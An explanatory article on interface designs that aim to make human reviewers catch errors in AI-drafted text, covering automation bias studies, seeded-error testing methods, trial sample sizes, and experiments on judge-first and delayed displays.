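# Interface designs meant to make people check AI drafts, and whether they work

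## Why reviewers approve faulty AI drafts

An AI draft is text or code that an AI system has written and that a reviewer must approve, edit or reject before anyone uses it. Doctors review AI drafts of replies to patients, programmers review code, and office staff review letters, notes and reports. This process is only as safe as the reviewer's ability to notice the AI's errors, and reviewers often approve drafts that contain them. Researchers have therefore tested changes to the review screen that might make people check more carefully. In experiments, some of these changes help and some do nothing. Showing an explanation beside the AI's answer has sometimes led people to accept more wrong output.

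More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians handle messages that patients send through secure websites called patient portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a 2025 npj Digital Medicine paper, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues simulated this work. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, editing the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a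 stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty drafts, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Depending on the draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty reply unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the reply and left the mistake in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a physician checked the draft.

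Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 95% found the drafts helpful. Biro and colleagues suspect that physicians missed errors partly because the other 14 drafts were sound, since people become less vigilant as a machine becomes more reliable. They also point to overwork, which makes anything that promises to lighten the workload attractive.

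The study is small, and all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it doesn't show how often they would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing unaided. Clinicians in real clinics can also ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of usage logs from a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts offered. Fewer faulty drafts therefore reach patients than the simulation alone would suggest. But the logs reveal little about how carefully clinicians read the drafts they used, and those drafts presumably looked right at first glance.

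### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or needlessly changing output that is right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a right answer or corrects a wrong one. Overreliance is the error experimenters see most often.

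Underreliance is also a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and randomly assigned some of them access to GPT-4, now an old model. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 working alone. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or that they prompted the model badly. A review screen that only made people suspicious of every draft could reduce overreliance without improving their decisions.

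Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models. It is one possible cause of overreliance, which experimenters can count draft by draft. Missing knowledge is another, since a physician who has not heard that the vaccination guidance changed will approve the outdated version without any bias. Experimenters cannot observe automation bias directly, so they infer it from answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted a trainee doctor's response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A trainee might have made the same mistake alone, so such counts need a comparison with unaided work. People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians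 received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this requires awareness but leaves the bias itself unregulated. As of December 2026, the requirement does not yet apply. Under the amending regulation of July 2026 on EUR-Lex, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

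### How far expertise protects

Specialists are harder to mislead than beginners, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

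When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The drop was smallest for the very experienced readers, but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI's error rate in the experiment was far above that of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers.

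In a later, smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers more than it did in Dratsch. Nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, the difference from Dratsch may be due to who took part, or to the task. In both studies, novices were the most susceptible.

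Training people about AI is the other obvious remedy, but in one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, faulty AI suggestions still impaired trained physicians' reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language-model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without added errors. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

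### Habit or calculation

Researchers have offered two accounts of why people accept wrong output, and the choice between them affects what a designer should build.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, the idea that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, effortful one, and mostly use the fast one. On this view, people working with an AI rarely weigh each suggestion on its merits, and instead act on a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation can reinforce this habit, because people may take its mere presence as a sign of competence without following the reasoning in it. The simulation with portal messages fits this account well enough, since after a run of good drafts, reviewers assume the next one is good too.

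If reviewers accept AI drafts out of habit, the interface should interrupt that habit. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions for this. These are interface steps that users must complete or sit through, and they are meant to make users think before accepting AI output. The idea comes from clinical medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. In an experiment with 199 people, the steps reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

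Sánchez raises a problem for this account. Studies of diagnostic error attribute about as much of it to missing knowledge as to hasty thinking, and attempts to reduce hasty thinking through training or prompts have had inconsistent results. An interruption gives reviewers time to use what they know, so it will probably help a physician who overlooked textbook signs of ketoacidosis. It probably won't help one who never learned that the vaccination guidance had changed, and who needs to see the current guidance on the screen.

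Vasconcelos and colleagues treat accepting a faulty AI answer as a choice, whereas Buçinca and colleagues treat it as a habit. A person facing an AI answer can do the task alone, verify the answer, or simply accept it. People weigh the effort and time each option takes against the accuracy or reward it brings, often without noticing, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile. They rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, because the stakes justify the effort. When verifying an answer takes about as much work as producing one, many people will skip the verification. The results of five experiments with mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported this account.

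Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 50 contains a serious error and that a proper check, with the patient's record open, takes three minutes. Even a reviewer who never misses an error then spends an average of two and a half hours checking for each one caught. If the AI improves to one error in 500 drafts, that rises to 25 hours. Because each draft is now safer, checking any one of them looks like a worse use of time. A conscientious reviewer with a full inbox can drift into approving everything through a series of decisions that each seem sensible.

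On this account, the designer should make checking easier, for instance by placing the relevant line of the record next to the claim that depends on it, or increase the consequences for reviewers who approve errors. The two accounts overlap, and Vasconcelos and colleagues regard forcing functions as a way of changing the effort involved. The accounts differ on whether a plain delay would help. If people accept drafts out of habit, a 30-second wait might break the habit, whatever else is on the screen. If they accept drafts to save effort, the wait doesn't make checking any easier, and a busy reviewer may spend the 30 seconds on another message.

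### What is harder about a whole draft

The experiments behind both accounts used single AI answers. Buçinca and colleagues had an AI suggest which ingredient to replace in a meal, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had an AI point to the exit of a maze. Dratsch's radiologists saw one AI rating per image. In each case, a person could compare the AI's answer with their own and notice a conflict. The results apply only partly to long drafts, because reviewers of those drafts face several difficulties that the participants did not.

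A draft makes many claims at once, and one click approves them all. If a reply contains 20 statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. The wrong statement appears among true ones written in the same confident tone. AI drafts also tend to be long. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, and every study that compared lengths found the AI's replies considerably longer than those people wrote. Clinicians in live pilots did not answer significantly faster with drafts, and in one pilot they spent more time reading.

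Checking a draft can also take as much work as writing it. Sánchez contrasts this with breast screening, where the AI marks a region of the image and the radiologist only has to look there. In a large Swedish trial, AI support of this kind raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. An open-ended conclusion in fluent prose doesn't show the reviewer where to look, and testing it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, since no trial in the review tested it directly. It is compatible with a Dartmouth College analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians, which found that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

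Reviewers can also miss errors of omission, where the draft leaves out something it should include. The reply about the child's stomach bug lacked a warning but contained no absurd sentence to alert the physician, who had to set the text aside and think about the child's symptoms to notice the gap. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI drafts in the Dartmouth study often skipped the follow-up questions a doctor would ask. A small eye-tracking experiment in Sánchez's review suggests how strongly a missing prompt can mislead reviewers. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors, so the size of the drop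 is a poor guide to ordinary screening, but the readers plainly treated unmarked images as safer.

Finally, the draft anchors the final version. People who see an AI's recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, and in earlier work that Buçinca and colleagues cite, people decided better when they made up their own minds first. That evidence again concerns single decisions, and the pull of a draft may well be stronger because it supplies the topics, their order and most of the words as well as a conclusion. A reviewer editing a reply about a stomach virus has to think to ask whether the illness is a stomach virus, because the draft doesn't raise that question.

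### The designs on offer

Designers have tried to restore checking at several points in the review. The screen can hide the draft for a fixed time, or until the reviewer asks for it, so that the reviewer reads the patient's message or the programming task first. A stricter version, meant to counter anchoring, requires reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the draft. Once the draft is visible, the software can add uncertainty highlights, which mark words or passages that a tool judges likely to be wrong but cannot mark omissions. It can also explain the AI's answer or link each claim to its source, in the hope of making a check quicker than a rewrite. Finally, the approve button can stay locked until the reviewer gives a reason for approving or answers a question about the draft.

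## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Before changing a review screen, an organisation needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss with the current one. Ordinary records don't contain that number, because nobody has marked which past drafts were faulty. A tester can measure it by putting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into realistic drafts, mixing these with sound drafts, giving the batch to reviewers and checking what happens to each mistake. Biro and colleagues did this with their 18 portal messages.

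### Planting the errors

The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the organisation's own tool makes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick way to collect examples. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, were piloting an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. They completed a short survey on each of 356 drafts, taking a median of 38 seconds per survey. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. The physicians were judging notes on their own patients, so the survey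 missed any errors they overlooked, but it still provides plenty of examples on which to base seeded errors.

A test needs at least three kinds of planted error: a wrong fact, an omission, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from correct facts. Testers should count each kind separately, because reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at catching another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewing systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Omissions may also be especially hard for clinicians to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes.

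A reviewer must also be able to find the error using what is on the screen or a click away. Otherwise the test measures what reviewers remember. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers changed a "2.25×" speed-up in a paper's introduction or abstract to "2.5×" and left the correct figure in the results. In a patient reply, the equivalent would be a wrong dose in the draft and the right one in the record.

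Seeded errors may also fit the surrounding text so badly that a reviewer could notice them without checking anything, which would make the interface seem more effective than it is. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters judged that 34% of 50 contradictions an AI had inserted into research papers did not fit the sentences around them. One remedy is to ask a colleague which sentence in the draft looks odd, without telling them where the error is or what the right answer is.

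*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four versions of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors, so that every combination of error type and severity appeared once across those three. The clean version shows how often a reviewer objects to something that is fine. In a test with human reviewers, each person would see only one version of a given paper.

The share of faulty drafts is a compromise between getting enough data and keeping the test realistic. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 AI answers, seven of which contained planted errors. With nearly half the items faulty, a small test yields a lot of data, but people who keep finding mistakes will probably start hunting for them, which will make the review look more effective than it is. One faulty draft in five is closer to real work, though still far more than most offices would tolerate. The tester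 also has to keep planted errors from reaching patients or customers, either by using a copy of the system or by having the software stop the message after approval.

### What to record

For each draft, the software logs whether the reviewer approved, edited or rejected it, and how long that took. Someone who doesn't know which screen the reviewer used then reads the final text. The logs and this reading provide four measures.

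The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts whose error the reviewer finds and corrects. Edits elsewhere in the text don't count. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised AI-written descriptions of film scenes for blind viewers. One added that a character in *Tangled* was hiding, which the draft had omitted, but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft had. Some edits introduced new mistakes.

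The rate of needless rejections is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects or changes in substance. Rewording a greeting doesn't count. Time per draft runs from opening the task to having a text ready to send, including any rewriting after a rejection. Final accuracy is the share of final texts, from both sound and faulty drafts, with no error that matters, whether the AI or the reviewer introduced it.

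An invented example shows why one number isn't enough. Two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are faulty. Each approves 900 and rejects 100, but Reviewer A rejects 10 of the faulty drafts and Reviewer B rejects 40. The last column adds someone who approves everything unread, and the last row assumes that a sound text replaces every rejected draft.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
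|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts approved | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 of 50 |
| Needless rejections | 90 of 950 (9.5%) | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 0 of 950 |
| Faulty drafts sent out | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 870 (87%) | 930 (93%) | 950 (95%) |
| Final accuracy | 96% | 99% | 95% |

Reviewers A and B look identical to a manager who checks approval rates, but A sends out four times as many faulty drafts as B. A is also barely reviewing. Rejecting 100 drafts at random would catch five faulty ones on average, and A catches only ten.

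Counting correct decisions can also be misleading. Because most drafts are sound, a reviewer who accepts every draft without reading it can make the most correct decisions. The count also treats a needless rejection as being as bad as a missed error, though the first takes some minutes of rewriting and the second may harm a patient's health.

The catch rate alone can also mislead, since a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 drafts would score 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well that person can tell when to follow it. A and B follow the AI equally often, but B is much better at telling when to. A new screen could change either the frequency or the judgment. If it raises both catches and needless rejections, it may only have made people more suspicious.

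### Why the easier measures mislead

Seeding drafts with errors takes work, while most organisations already have figures such as editing time. But editing time doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. If faster counts as better, the second analyst scores higher. Long editing times don't prove care either, because a reviewer can spend them on tone.

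Lijo tested part of this idea with an AI model as the reviewer. When he told the model that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows how less checking can be mistaken for faster work.

Stated trust is also a poor guide because people often don't act on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that they doubted AI's competence, but they still relied on it heavily. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.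 On a later question where the assistant disagreed with them, they gave way to the reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Participants without this feedback rated the two assistants differently for deceptiveness, but gave way to the reliable one 38% of the time and to the unreliable one 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

Like the group without feedback, a reviewer who approves a faulty letter and never hears about it again has little to base a trust rating on.

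Asking reviewers how carefully they check works no better. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people who solved problems with AI over three rounds. On one problem, 80.0% were confident they could prove the solution correct, but only 47.8% had it right. Surveys can still show whether reviewers hate a screen and so will work around it, but they can't replace a measured catch rate.

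### How much of the draft survives

Many hospitals and software vendors compare the draft with the final text, because a computer can do this for every document at no cost. The most common measure is edit distance. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* uses a standard version, which counts the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final text and divides that by the length of the longer of the two. Zero means that the reviewer changed nothing. Hospital doctors in that study also rated the edited summaries without knowing whether a person or the AI had written the original, a step that most users of edit distance leave out.

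Other measures detect shared words or meaning. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying them to sentences and paragraphs as well as whole texts, since a person may accept one claim in a draft and reject the next. It also lists planted errors as the way to test whether people can tell fluent text from correct text.

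A score for how similar a text is to an AI draft means little without a baseline. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write about a short story, once with an AI suggestion on the screen and once without. They compared both sets of texts with the suggestion, including those by writers who had not seen it. On a measure of shared meaning with a maximum of 1, the unaided texts scored 0.642 and the aided texts scored 0.676, a difference that could be due to chance. Word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108. Shared boilerplate can also inflate scores. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a professional completed a form starting from an AI draft, and 26% of the ten-word sequences in the finished document also appeared in the blank form.

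Even a good edit-distance score can't show whether the reviewer caught any errors. Welzel and Vincent used only accurate suggestions, and they call what they measured adoption, reserving "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. The edit distance is zero when a reviewer reads a sound draft closely and sends it unchanged, but also when a reviewer sends a faulty draft without reading it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who replaced "one pump" with "500 mg" in the entry for an epilepsy drug. In a 300-word note, that change adds less to the edit distance than a rewritten greeting does.

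Similarity is more useful for watching trends. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across the Davis physicians, and 14.9% of the notes with editing data were not edited at all. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking such figures to notice when physicians become less vigilant. But if edits fall over six months, the drafts may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading them, and a round of seeded errors is needed to tell which.

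### What to compare

A trial of a new screen has to randomly assign reviewers to either the new screen or the current one, which shows the plain draft. The difference in results between the two groups is the effect of the design. Two further comparisons show whether the whole arrangement is worth having.

One comparison is work done without any AI, which shows how many of the errors people would have made anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that the older way of scoring counts a person as overreliant whenever the AI and the final answer are both wrong, even if the person had already answered wrongly alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments included a set-up where people answered before seeing the advice, which shows who changed their mind. This method is risky in a trial of review screens, because asking for a judgement before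 showing the draft is itself one of the designs being tested. A separate group that writes from scratch avoids the problem. Since their texts contain no planted errors, the auditor has to score every text against the same checklist for the case, for example whether the reply sends a patient with signs of a clot to urgent care.

If reviewers are scarce, the same people can review both with and without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with simulated AI results that were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The unaided reading gives each radiologist a baseline, but it always came first, so familiarity with the images may have affected the later readings.

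The other comparison is the AI alone, with every draft going out unreviewed. If reviewers don't do better than that, the review adds work without improving safety. Measuring this baseline requires no participants, only an audit of the drafts the tool produces in actual use. The seeded batch can't be used for this because the tester decided how many of its drafts were bad.

For the same reason, testers have to adjust trial results to the error rate in real use before judging a screen. In another invented example, 50 of every 1,000 real drafts are faulty, and a new screen cuts the share of errors that reviewers miss from 60% to 45%. The number of faulty drafts that get through falls from 30 to 22.5. But if the new screen also leads reviewers to introduce errors into 1% more of the 950 sound drafts, it adds 9.5 bad texts, more than the 7.5 it prevents.

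Lijo proposes dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. The result is a break-even point, and the tool is worth using only if the average error does less harm than losing that much time. For a screen that is slower but safer, the same method divides the extra time by the number of errors prevented. If the new screen adds one minute per draft, prevents 7.5 errors per 1,000 drafts and introduces no new ones, each prevented error takes about 133 extra minutes. An office where a wrong letter takes ten minutes to correct shouldn't adopt the screen, but a clinic where a missed clot can kill probably should.

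### How many reviews a trial needs

Small trials of review screens mostly produce noise. Take the same fall in missed errors, from 60% to 45%, and suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of faulty drafts that each group must review:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

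The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Drafts without errors must be added to the calculated sample size, because the catch rate is measured only on drafts with errors.

This assumes that every review is independent. In practice, one reviewer handles several faulty drafts, and a careless reviewer tends to be careless with all of them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if reviewers don't differ and 1 if each reviewer either catches everything or misses everything. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of faulty drafts per reviewer. With four drafts each and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. Each group then needs about 270 reviews from 68 reviewers, so a two-group trial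 needs 136 people. At an ICC of 0.4 it would need 188, which is a good reason to estimate the ICC in a pilot first.

Giving each reviewer more drafts reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only to a point. With an ICC of 0.2, a group needs 41 reviewers if each one checks 20 faulty drafts, and at least 34 however many drafts each one checks. The 20 physicians in Biro's study produced 80 reviews of faulty drafts. That was enough to show that physicians miss many errors, but it is less than a third of the reviews one group in this trial needs.

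Results cluster by draft as well as by reviewer, because some seeded errors are harder to spot than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* accounts for this by grouping its results by error, with 145 errors in all. A trial that shows every reviewer the same four faulty drafts mainly measures responses to those four drafts, however many reviewers take part. It is better to write several dozen seeded errors and give each reviewer a different handful.

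An organisation that can't find 136 reviewers can have each one use both screens, which cancels out much of the difference between careful and careless people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested each reader both ways, and its 360 readings exceeded its calculated minimum. But a reviewer who spends the morning on a screen that forces checking may keep checking on the plain one in the afternoon, which would make the new design look weaker than it is. Half of the reviewers should therefore start with each screen, and the tester should compare the first sessions separately.

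## Choosing when the reviewer sees the draft

Designers can hold back the AI draft until the reviewer has recorded a judgement (judge-first), a fixed time has passed (delayed) or the reviewer clicks a button (on-request). Buçinca and colleagues tested all three in the experiment that introduced cognitive forcing functions to AI interfaces.

### The meal experiment

They recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly tried to replace ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates, choosing each time from a menu of about ten. Random guessing would find the right ingredient about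 10% of the time and the right pair about 1%.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the others, it left the ingredient with the most carbohydrates off its list of recognised ingredients and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was a low-carbohydrate food. A participant could catch this by looking for the starchy food in the photo, much as a doctor could catch a missing warning by going back to the patient's message.

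One design had no AI, only the photo and the menus. Two "explanation" designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately. The simpler one showed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four substitutes, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The other also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.

The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but did not show them right away. In the on-request version, participants had to click a button to see them. In the judge-first version, they answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the delayed version, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with one design and 12 with another, and the AI was wrong on three of each 12.

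| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best substitute, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best substitute when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

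When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but those people still did far worse than people who had never seen the AI. Across all the questions, forcing did not significantly change accuracy, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted an improvement. No group did as well as the AI alone, which found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

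Overall accuracy stayed flat because the gain on the AI's mistakes seems to have come with a loss on the questions it got right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for those questions, but they made up three quarters of the total, so we can estimate it. The estimate is (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72 for the explanation designs and, by the same method, 0.67 for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right.

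If those numbers held elsewhere, forcing would raise the share of correct decisions only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5 ÷ 24 ≈ 21%). With a tool that errs once in 20 drafts, it would lower that share by nearly four points. The threshold is very uncertain because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. It also gives equal weight to needless rejections and missed errors, as any count of correct decisions does. Still, testing with an AI that is wrong about one time in four, as most of the experiments on timing do, clearly makes forcing designs look better than they would with a more accurate tool.

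The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no basis for preferring judge-first to a delay or a button. It also compared forcing with explanations, and no group saw the AI's suggestion alone. If the explanations made people more trusting, the gain over a plain screen would be smaller than the gain shown in the table.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, but the evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance, and they found the task equally difficult with either type.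 The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. Higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task more difficult tended to be better at spotting the ingredient. An organisation that pilots several screens and keeps the one its reviewers like best could therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

### What happens when the AI's answer appears

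Judge-first designs are meant to prevent anchoring. That only works if people keep their initial judgement after seeing the AI's answer, and in two experiments, members of the public often didn't.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their screen on software that public officials use, with one button to confirm the AI's assessment and another to modify it. Officials in Catalonia who use such a system to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's verdict matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, and the others judged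 first.

In the third case, 66% of the judge-first group gave the right answer before they saw the AI's verdict, which was wrong. Once they had seen it and could confirm or modify it, only 43% were right. At the same step, 34% of the group that saw the AI's verdict first were right, and the difference between the groups could be chance. Only ten of the 74 people in the judge-first group ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the right answer and the other 32 settled on "medium". The AI's mistake seems to have made people unsure of a conclusion that the testimony supported.

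People who judged unaided also did worse in the two cases where the AI's verdict was correct. Of these people, 35% judged both defendants correctly, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the verdict.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases. When the testimony cleared a defendant but the AI called them probably guilty, the average rating was 18 among people who hadn't yet seen the AI's verdict and 28 among people who had. This is good evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't show that judging first leads to a better final verdict, because the experiment compared unaided judgements with aided ones.

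Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and then saw it again with one of six kinds of support. The researchers classed four of these as forcing functions: confidence levels, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions generated by the AI, and a chart of the participant's and the AI's past performance. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment shows how often people kept their first answers, but not what effect answering first had.

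The AI was wrong in 486 of 2,160 cases. In 203 of those, the participant's first answer was right, but in 94 of the 203 (46%), the participant dropped it after seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 42% to 26%, and when it was right, accuracy rose from 71% to 80%. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 65% to 68%, but the AI alone would have scored 77.5%.

The results for the individual designs are less useful. Accuracy rose significantly when the AI's confidence levels were displayed, but not when participants had to enter their own confidence or answer the AI's questions. With 18 people per design, the study could easily have missed a real but modest benefit. The text also attributes a significant fall in trust to the AI's questions, while the accompanying table lists the same figures under the performance chart.

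### Radiologists who record a reading first

Professionals may stick to a first judgement more than the public does. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. An AI that the company was considering using estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the flags alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

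Radiologists who saw the flags from the start followed them more often, marking 71% of the flagged findings as present, against 65% in the judge-first group. Anchoring was clearest in findings just either side of the 60% line, where the AI's estimates were nearly the same but only those above the line were flagged. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately identified 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. In the judge-first group the figures were 25% and 40%, a much smaller jump.

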